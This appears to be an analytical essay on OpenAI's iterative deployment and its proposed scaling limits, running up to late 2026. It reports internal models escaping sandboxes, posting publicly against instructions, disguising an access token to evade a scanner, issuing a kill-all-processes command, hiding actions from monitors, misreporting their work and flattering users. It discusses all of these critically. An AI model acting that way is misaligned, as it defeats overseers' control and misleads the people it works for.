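OpenAI can learn less from tests than it once could, because its models often recognise them. That makes it more dependent on what it learns from real use, which is the purpose of iterative deployment. Its case for the practice consists of four claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

- Developers learn from weaker models how to make stronger ones safe.
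- People, companies and governments get time to adjust to each level of ability before the next one arrives.
- No single launch has to go right the first time, because early mistakes happen while little is at stake.
- An early start leads to slower progress later, because it leaves less unused computing capacity for a sudden jump.

All four come from *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the plan OpenAI published in February 2023. Two years later, OpenAI wrote that if progress is continuous, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It also conceded that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In April 2026, Altman added that iterative deployment was not meant to be the company's only safety strategy.

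### Alexander and Soares on the 2023 plan

Scott Alexander responded in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compared OpenAI to an imaginary oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat, but keeps drilling in the meantime. He argued that releasing even harmless chatbots shortens the time left to prepare. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, but he blamed OpenAI for much of the acceleration.

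He also pointed out that OpenAI's argument for gradual change didn't support its pace. A company that took the argument seriously would release a model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4.

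Alexander then guessed at better arguments OpenAI might have had in mind. One was that a careful company should build a lead now so that it can slow down later, when models are dangerous enough to be worth studying. Another was that a frightening but survivable accident would unite people against the danger, and would be better five years before superintelligence than five months before. He doubted both arguments. Leads in AI had rarely lasted, and the safety researchers he knew already had plenty to study. Both arguments also relied on companies and governments behaving well later, when they would have more to gain by behaving badly.

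Nate Soares had commented on a draft that Altman showed him before publication. He welcomed OpenAI's promise to act as if the risks were existential, but he did not think deploying weak systems would give anyone more than one chance with a strong one. He expected abilities to change sharply at some point, however gradually companies released their products. He also suspected the argument for gradual deployment was a rationalisation for continuing to do exciting work. OpenAI had promised to change its plans significantly if the dangers of deployment outweighed the benefits, but Soares found this promise too vague to interpret.

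This is an early form of the argument he later made with Yudkowsky, that developers must succeed on the first attempt. Developers can learn from a chatbot that insults its users because they are still in charge afterwards, but practice with such models might not prepare them for the first model able to overpower them. Even if practice does help, a run of uneventful releases is limited evidence of safety. If every release carried a 5% chance of disaster, a company would still have about a 36% chance of making 20 releases without one.

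OpenAI hoped to "minimize" situations with only one chance to get things right, not to eliminate them, which is a more modest aim than its critics sometimes imply. OpenAI's record shows that gradual release helps with the many failures that fall short of catastrophe.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI first released a model in stages in 2019, with GPT-2. In February it published a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the larger ones for fear of misuse. It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Outside researchers studied the larger versions in the meantime. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the samples. By November, researchers at Cornell had found that readers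 rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Another group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it.

The stages therefore produced evidence that affected the decision. But much of it came from researchers whom OpenAI had given private access, so it supports careful study before release at least as well as it supports release. The delay also had limited effect on competitors. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large.

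Miles Brundage disputes OpenAI's view that its worry about GPT-2 was misplaced. He worked on the release and helped write OpenAI's report on it, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). He denied that any of the caution came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He was more worried that OpenAI seemed to be setting a standard of proof under which anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

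The worry about GPT-2 looks premature, but it had some basis, and the absence of harm from the model doesn't show that the caution was a mistake. OpenAI predicted in 2019 that misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably, and that happened. By March 2022 the company had caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3.

GPT-3 also provides the best evidence that deployment teaches things research does not. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier influence campaigns relied on long articles. Real users instead asked for spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, and a pilot study found that the length limits had little effect on violations. Brundage and Jan Leike, who later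 became two of OpenAI's best-known critics, co-wrote the paper and so agreed that OpenAI had learned a lot from deployment.

Releasing models step by step lets a developer correct its mistakes only if it can still withdraw the model. OpenAI could act on what it learned from GPT-3 because it ran the model on its own servers, where it could watch how people used it and cut off their access. It had no such control over GPT-2 once anyone could download the parameters.

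### The over-flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost any idea a user proposed. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. Many users complained, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. The company admitted that it had not caught the problem before launch.

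Iterative deployment worked here roughly as OpenAI describes it. Users exposed a fault within days, while the company could still undo the change. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI concluded developers should test for personality problems as they would for any other safety risk. But the harm fell on users, some of whom may have been in a fragile state of mind. Seven weeks earlier, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, had told Nolan that gradual rollouts could expose the public to harmful behaviour before a company had dealt with it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

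The case is a poor guide to harder ones for two reasons. Users noticed the flattery because it appeared in their own conversations, but they might never notice a coding agent that concealed a failed test. User feedback, which can teach a developer to please its users, also helped cause the fault. According to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI said it had given too much weight in training to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings.

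It is also unclear how well the lesson lasted, since Chang found sycophancy rising with capability across the GPT-5 models.

### Time to adapt, and time for rivals

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's successive models would differ so little. OpenAI has since released models more often, with GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6 and 6.2 all coming out within about 12 months.

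Frequent releases make it easier to learn from each model, but they leave less time to adapt to it. A legislature or a school system gains little from seven small releases in a year, because it has to adapt to the same total change as it would with one large release. OpenAI can offer both easier learning and enough time to adapt only if its models improve slowly overall.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, written by one researcher at Soares's institute, raises the same problem with OpenAI's word "continuous". Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, but that trend can be extremely steep. OpenAI expected the world to change more after AGI than it has since the 1500s, and expected this change to start within a few years. Even if people predicted all of it, they might not be able to keep up.

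Still, governments usually respond to problems they can see, so they would be worse prepared if a company worked in secret and released only the final system. This is a good reason to prefer gradual release to a single launch, but it doesn't justify releasing the next model sooner.

Each release may also speed up the next one by helping competitors. It shows them what is possible, and they can train on the model's answers. Alexander observed that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months, and that small companies had matched its image generator, DALL-E, just as quickly. OpenAI can reply that rivals who catch up this fast would have built similar models anyway. They did replicate GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding it. But that reply covers only technical knowledge. ChatGPT also showed that a huge number of people wanted such a product, which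 gave every competitor a reason to spend more. Nobody can say how fast the field would have moved otherwise, but this effect probably shortened the time that gradual release was supposed to provide.

### The argument about unused capacity

The last of OpenAI's four claims is the least intuitive. In 2023 the company wrote that many of its staff thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and progress slowly after that. They expected an early arrival to slow later progress "due to less of a compute overhang", meaning less existing computing capacity that developers have not yet used in their most advanced models.

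Suppose the world's computing capacity doubles every year. A developer that always uses as much as it can will train a model with twice the compute each year, and people will encounter the improvements one at a time. If all developers stop training new models for five years while chipmakers carry on, the first model after the pause can use 32 times as much compute as the last one before it, so five years of improvements could arrive at once.

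Two outsiders tried to give the strongest version of this case in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, although neither fully accepted it. They thought that the few leading laboratories, then all in the West, would find it easier to agree on safety than a larger group would later. They also argued that time is more useful once very powerful systems exist, because researchers can experiment on them and governments can see what they are regulating. It could therefore make sense for a developer to give up some time now to have more later. One commenter on the post guessed that a pause gains about six months now and loses three later. On those figures, pressing ahead makes sense only if a later month is more than twice as useful as a month now.

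OpenAI's behaviour soon made the argument look doubtful. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, published in Obsolete, that the extra chips would enlarge the overhang Altman had worried about a year before. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise anything like that sum, but thought even 1% of it would nearly double the world's annual spending on chipmaking equipment.

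Chips could still be an overhang while developers are using them, though Altman could answer that they are not. Most chips now in use are used to answer customers' questions or run experiments, and their owners could switch them to something else fairly quickly. If a developer built an AI that could do research by itself, the developer could move a large share of its chips to running copies of that AI. The more chips it had, the more progress could suddenly speed up.

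Starting early has also left other sources of sudden progress in place. When OpenAI made the argument in 2023, developers could still scale a great deal just by spending more money, and they have done so since. Researchers also continue to find large improvements in algorithmic efficiency. So the argument is a reasonable warning against a long pause in which chip production continues, but it does little to justify speeding up AI development and chip production together.

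### Leike's resignation

Lessons from each release make the next one safer only if the company puts enough effort into acting on them. Leike thought that OpenAI did not. When he resigned as co-leader of the superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that over the previous years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* reported that he wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. He was concerned that it was not on course to solve these problems. Half a dozen people familiar with his team told Fortune that OpenAI had never provided the 20% of its compute it had promised the team.

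Altman and Brockman published a joint reply within days, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduced in full. They wrote that there was "no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI" and that learning from experience could help guide them. They promised a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing, and said they were willing to delay releasing a model that did not yet meet their safety bar.

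This did not really answer Leike. The lack of a playbook explains why OpenAI has to learn as it goes, but not why the team preparing for the hardest problems was short of compute. If anything, it makes the complaint more serious, because a company that expects surprises needs more capacity to deal with them.

Altman and Brockman also said that developers would need to think carefully about what they connect future systems to during training. OpenAI's worst known failures, two years later, involved what its systems were connected to during training.

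### Failures before release

The strongest recent objection to relying on iterative deployment is that the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models customers did not have, so customers could not have found the faults behind them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, and the model that reached the internet in September was still in training. The danger begins when a capable model can use tools, which may be months before its public launch.

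*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes an earlier set of failures. They involved an internal model designed to work unattended for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. When OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to the model, it saw behaviour that its tests had missed.

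In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, its internal messaging service, but the contest rules asked for submissions on GitHub, which is public. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, then posted there. Earlier models had given up at this point, so OpenAI's experience with them was no guide to what this one would do. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but it couldn't take back the idea, which other contestants had already seen. Six later record-setting entries cited the submission, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7.

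In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program reassemble them when it ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, and OpenAI's controls had mostly checked one action at a time.

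OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, which also helped it stay aligned for longer.
- It built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

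OpenAI then replayed a few of the earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low-severity. That judgement was lenient in at least one case, where the model issued a command to kill every process it could on its machine and did no damage only because the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

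The company presented this as a success for iterative deployment, and starting with a few users did let it find and fix faults before more people had the model. But internal deployment provides only some of the benefits OpenAI claimed in 2023. The public gets no time to adapt to a model it doesn't know about. Outsiders can't look for faults, and OpenAI alone decides which failures are serious and which to publish. The model also got around the limits on access, so they did less to contain mistakes than they should have. Altman had foreseen this weakness before he co-founded OpenAI. MIRI recalls that he wrote in 2015 that he was not very optimistic that measures such as keeping development on isolated computers would stop anything except accidental errors.

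The lessons did not spread reliably even within OpenAI. By the time of the Hugging Face incident, the company had apparently given the long-running model its new monitor, but it was not running its misalignment monitors on the cybersecurity test from which the agents escaped.

Internal use is likely to matter more as models improve. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a model became too risky for general release, it might restrict the model to trusted users or release only the tools and technologies the model had developed. This would reduce misuse by the public, but the most capable models would then work mainly inside OpenAI, with access to its code and computers. The automated researcher that OpenAI wants by 2028 would do its most important work there, helping to build its own successors. Progress could then seem sudden to outsiders, even if OpenAI's staff had watched it happen step by step.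 For iterative deployment to cover such systems, OpenAI would have to apply it from the first training run in which a model can use tools, long before deciding whether to sell the model.

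## When would OpenAI stop scaling, and what has it done so far?

OpenAI has never said at what point it would stop scaling permanently. Its published rules set conditions for continuing. In 2026 it halted parts of its training twice, for two weeks and then for 11 days, both times after models escaped from the environments meant to contain them. In November it proposed that all leading developers accept a common limit, but it didn't suggest what that should be.

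### Promises from 2018 and 2023

The oldest rule comes from the 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

This rule covers only a race that OpenAI is losing. OpenAI also decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, so it never has to act while it believes it is ahead or its rivals are reckless. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were openly invoking the arrival of AGI, based on their own models.

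*Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was OpenAI's first discussion of a limit that would bind the leading developer. In it, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that developers could agree to cap how much frontier capability grows each year. They also thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect any project above a threshold of capability or compute. They said companies could begin following such rules voluntarily.

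The three men did not want to stop altogether. They thought preventing superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's most detailed rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. The latest version appears to be the second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. It covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each has two thresholds:

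| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
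| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and strong security while it develops the model. For self-improvement, High requires only the security. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Until it has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

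The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, which in 2025 it called "a living document" that it expected to keep updating.

The Critical threshold for self-improvement comes closest to a rule about scaling itself. A model reaches it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by producing, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could go through about three generations before the second test required it to stop.

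The result would also depend on how OpenAI measured a generation. Its progress sped up sharply in 2026 when measured by pretraining loss, but not when measured by capability indexes.

Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

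These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't prevent one. Companies that followed them could not undercut one another, but they could all gradually lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company that didn't. As other companies release more lightly protected models, it also becomes easier to argue that one more adds little risk. OpenAI did not cite this clause when it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical.

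### What OpenAI did in 2026

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and paused work on it that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | It disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| 28 August | It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September | It rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity |
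| 3 September | It released GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions |
| 6 September | Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns |
| About 20 September | It paused training of its most capable models |
| Late September | It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | It resumed training |
| 17 November | It released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| 22 November | Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people |

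The two-week pause in August followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then resumed some of that work under tighter controls. It described the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it also said its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing.

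In the same post OpenAI set out a stopping rule for individual runs. Monitors must now watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much compute as running the models it watched. The rule is much more specific than anything OpenAI has published about when to stop scaling, but it stops only the activity that set off the alarm.

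Separately, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its Astra model might reach a Critical rating, based on its performance in tests over the previous few days. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), after the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

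Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is debatable. Version 2 sets no standard for safeguards at the Critical level, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI was still promising a revision. By then it had announced stricter controls, paused the Astra work that didn't meet them and allowed the rest to continue. On a strict reading, OpenAI broke the framework by continuing development before it had a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the new controls were that standard. The framework gives nobody outside the company the authority to settle the question.

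OpenAI delayed Astra, but released it two days after confirming its Critical rating. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people working on defence. In tests where people tried to get around the model's restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other filters and monitoring to catch the rest, and warned that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

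### Pachocki's call for slowdowns

Three days after the launch, and nine days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, Pachocki published the essay in which he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. He thought the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI, but he didn't want this to become "an excuse for recklessness". He promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", but gave no criteria for deciding when that would be.

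He also wanted to turn company policies such as the Preparedness Framework into mandatory safety standards for continued development. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

The timing made the essay easy to mock. Curi and colleagues reported that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, responded that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A more charitable explanation is that Pachocki thinks OpenAI must stay at the frontier to have any influence, so he can consistently want everyone to slow down while his own company keeps going. But every rival can use the same argument, and if all of them do, nobody will slow down voluntarily. That is presumably why he also asked for mandatory rules.

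### The September pause and the return to training

OpenAI did pause again two weeks later, but in response to another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. It disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

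OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. It barred the models from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a fairly low standard, since routes that are harder to exploit could remain.

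Outside checks were limited. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year, in which they found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI's log-perplexity would fall by only about 0.01 in that time. The pauses may have set pretraining back by even less, because OpenAI did not report halting it in either case. OpenAI described the August pause as one in reinforcement learning, and in October it resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models. Its November proposals, however, would limit pretraining.

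### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, while training was paused, without citing a threshold in its framework. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model fell short of what OpenAI wanted in staying within what users had authorised and in telling them what work it had done. This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes withhold a finished product because of how it behaves, but the decision delayed the next Astra by only about seven weeks.

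GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, had a related tendency to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI found it worse in this respect than the previous public model, but it may still have been better than the shelved one.

The release also shows how quickly a Critical rating became normal. Both GPT-6.2 models are Critical for cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), and the cheaper one, Sol, costs a quarter as much per token as Astra. A week later, less than three months after it first rated a model Critical, OpenAI put a version of GPT-6.2 with the same rating into ordinary ChatGPT conversations for paying subscribers. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that this version's safeguards are meant to match those on the other two models.

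GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High for self-improvement. The 2025 framework requires stronger security at that level but no slowdown. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, though the framework didn't require it. The next threshold in that category is Critical, at which OpenAI would again have to halt until standards exist.

### The November proposals

In his post of 22 November, Pachocki argued that developers should watch pretraining more closely than the automation of AI research. He feared that AI could find a series of fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, just as it had suddenly begun solving open mathematics problems. He expected AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration in pretraining safe.

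Pachocki therefore proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. They would then set further limits in the same way. He also wanted shared norms for testing these models, and for challenging the case that they are safe, to be in place by the time anyone first uses them.

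Pachocki's limit differs from the 2023 idea of limiting growth per year. An annual limit gives everyone more time but lets development continue even if safety research fails, while Pachocki's would stop development until the research succeeds. If the milestone proved very hard to reach, developers might face a long halt and would have a strong incentive to weaken it.

He chose perplexity partly because it reflects better methods as well as larger computers. A limit on compute would not account for better methods, which probably explain much of the gap in loss between GPT-4 and Microsoft's MAI-2. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, made a similar point in comments collected by thezvi. Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than compute alone.

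On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further than Pachocki, writing for OpenAI that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Pachocki's proposal would let developers continue once they could monitor their models well enough, but Altman and Brockman wanted a limit even on perfectly aligned AI, because people might not be able to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

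They also supported Pachocki's thresholds and said the conditions for passing the first should focus on monitorability. They wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future.

A limit relative to people is much harder to define than a limit on loss. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ, but it has no human reference point, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that a model is twice or ten times as intelligent as a programmer. Models are also far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, so two developers could disagree about whether the same system exceeded a limit. Altman and Brockman left it to society to decide how far AI should surpass people, without suggesting a way to decide. In 2023 they had wanted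 people around the world to decide the bounds for AI democratically, but admitted they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for it.

### How a limit might work for a model at 0.73

OpenAI's best internal model reportedly has a log-perplexity of 0.73, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Suppose developers set the first limit at 0.70, a number chosen here only for illustration. It could work like this:

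1. OpenAI predicts the loss of its next base model before training it, as it did with GPT-4. If loss follows the corrected Chinchilla formula and has a floor between 0.5 and 0.6, getting from 0.73 to 0.70 takes roughly two to four times the compute. Better methods would reduce that, so one ordinary step up in scale could reach the limit.
2. OpenAI plans a smaller run, or measures the loss during training and stops at 0.70. This is easier than stopping at a dangerous skill, which developers may not discover until they test for it.
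3. OpenAI can keep selling and post-training its existing models. It can also train cheaper models that predict equally well, but not a model that predicts better.
4. Researchers work on monitoring until it passes an agreed test. The test might require monitors to catch 99% of sabotage attempts by a model told to hide them.
5. Someone confirms the result, and developers agree on the next limit, perhaps 0.65, and the next milestone.

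There would be little time to set this up. At its recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about ten weeks and 0.68 in about 17. At its slower pace before 2026, it would have taken about 16 months to reach 0.70.

Developers would also have to decide how much margin to leave. If new abilities appear at 0.70, a limit of 0.70 won't stop developers from reaching them. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart, so Pachocki's range could easily be wrong by 0.03. A more cautious limit might be 0.73, which would require OpenAI to stop immediately.

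A common limit restricts the leading company first. At OpenAI's recent pace, Microsoft could improve on its score of 0.819 for about nine months before it reached 0.70. OpenAI's proposal would restrict it more than its rivals if it is ahead of everyone, but would help it catch up if Anthropic is ahead. Outsiders can't tell which company is ahead because Anthropic has not published comparable scores.

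The milestone needs to be defined as carefully as the number. Since August OpenAI has run detectors that examine a model's internal activity at every token, so it could claim that it already has a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A test like the one in step 4 would prevent that claim. OpenAI would probably fail the test today, because Astra sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors when told to.

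### What a perplexity limit would miss

The biggest gap in a limit on loss is that it can stop one model while allowing a more capable one. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go far below GPT-4's loss, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but probably allowed GPT-5.2, which was far more capable.

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't measure advances outside pretraining, so he would combine it with other measurements, which he didn't specify. Without those measurements, a limit on pretraining would push developers to spend more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue goals by unintended means.

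A limit on pretraining would still help with monitoring in one way, by keeping models more dependent on written reasoning that people can read.

PYMNTS reported that Google DeepMind researchers have raised a different doubt, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. This matters less for a safety limit than for a ranking of models. A limit can still work if it unnecessarily stops some harmless models with low loss, but it fails if dangerous models can have high loss, as the example of GPT-5.2 suggests they might.

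Differences in tokens already make companies hard to compare, and they would also let developers get around the limit. A developer whose model scored 0.70 could switch to tokens about 5% longer, and an equally good model would then score about 0.74, which would seem safely short of the limit. Reporting bits per byte, as Suleyman suggested, would fix this.

Companies could still manipulate their scores through their choice of training data. Unlike with ordinary benchmarks, companies under a limit would want to do badly on this test. If the test used code, a company could train on less code and get a worse score from a model that was just as capable in other ways. The test would therefore need several kinds of text, and companies couldn't be allowed to see it in advance. METR has already compared the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves, so an outside body could hold the test and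 run it if companies gave it access.

OpenAI has not proposed a specific limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In this respect the November proposals are weaker than OpenAI's earlier ones. In 2023 it wanted an international authority with inspectors, and in September 2026 Pachocki wanted mandatory standards that auditors or governments would enforce.

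### Support, and resistance

Support so far is mostly for publishing the scores. Suleyman fully backed what he called OpenAI's transparency initiative and committed Microsoft to reporting its pretraining progress on a common test. He saw this as a step towards coordination on pacing but didn't accept a limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR went a little further, calling perplexity a natural measure to track and to "create limits around" in many possible pacing arrangements. Mowshowitz supported it as one measure among several and urged every frontier developer to publish its scores.

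Anthropic's position is less clear. According to Mowshowitz, it has said it prefers to judge models by testing their capabilities but has not named a specific alternative measure. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin urged the company to release its perplexity scores even if it doesn't think they are a good basis for pacing. He suspected, without inside information, that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contains them.

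Securities law may be part of the reason for Anthropic's silence. The company had just sold shares to the public, and publishing new figures before its quiet period ended on 14 December could have exposed it to lawsuits. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan did publicly question loss as a measure. Anthropic had also told investors that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

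In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had presented to employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree would be hard. In November, Altman suggested a possible starting point. Developers had already agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards, and he thought discussing perplexity could further that work.

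The US government has shown little interest in slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, two days after Pachocki's essay, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. His objection applies to any limit that covers only American companies. Pachocki had urged governments to make international coordination a top priority, but neither November post explains how to bring China into an agreement, or whether OpenAI would respect a limit if Chinese developers did not.
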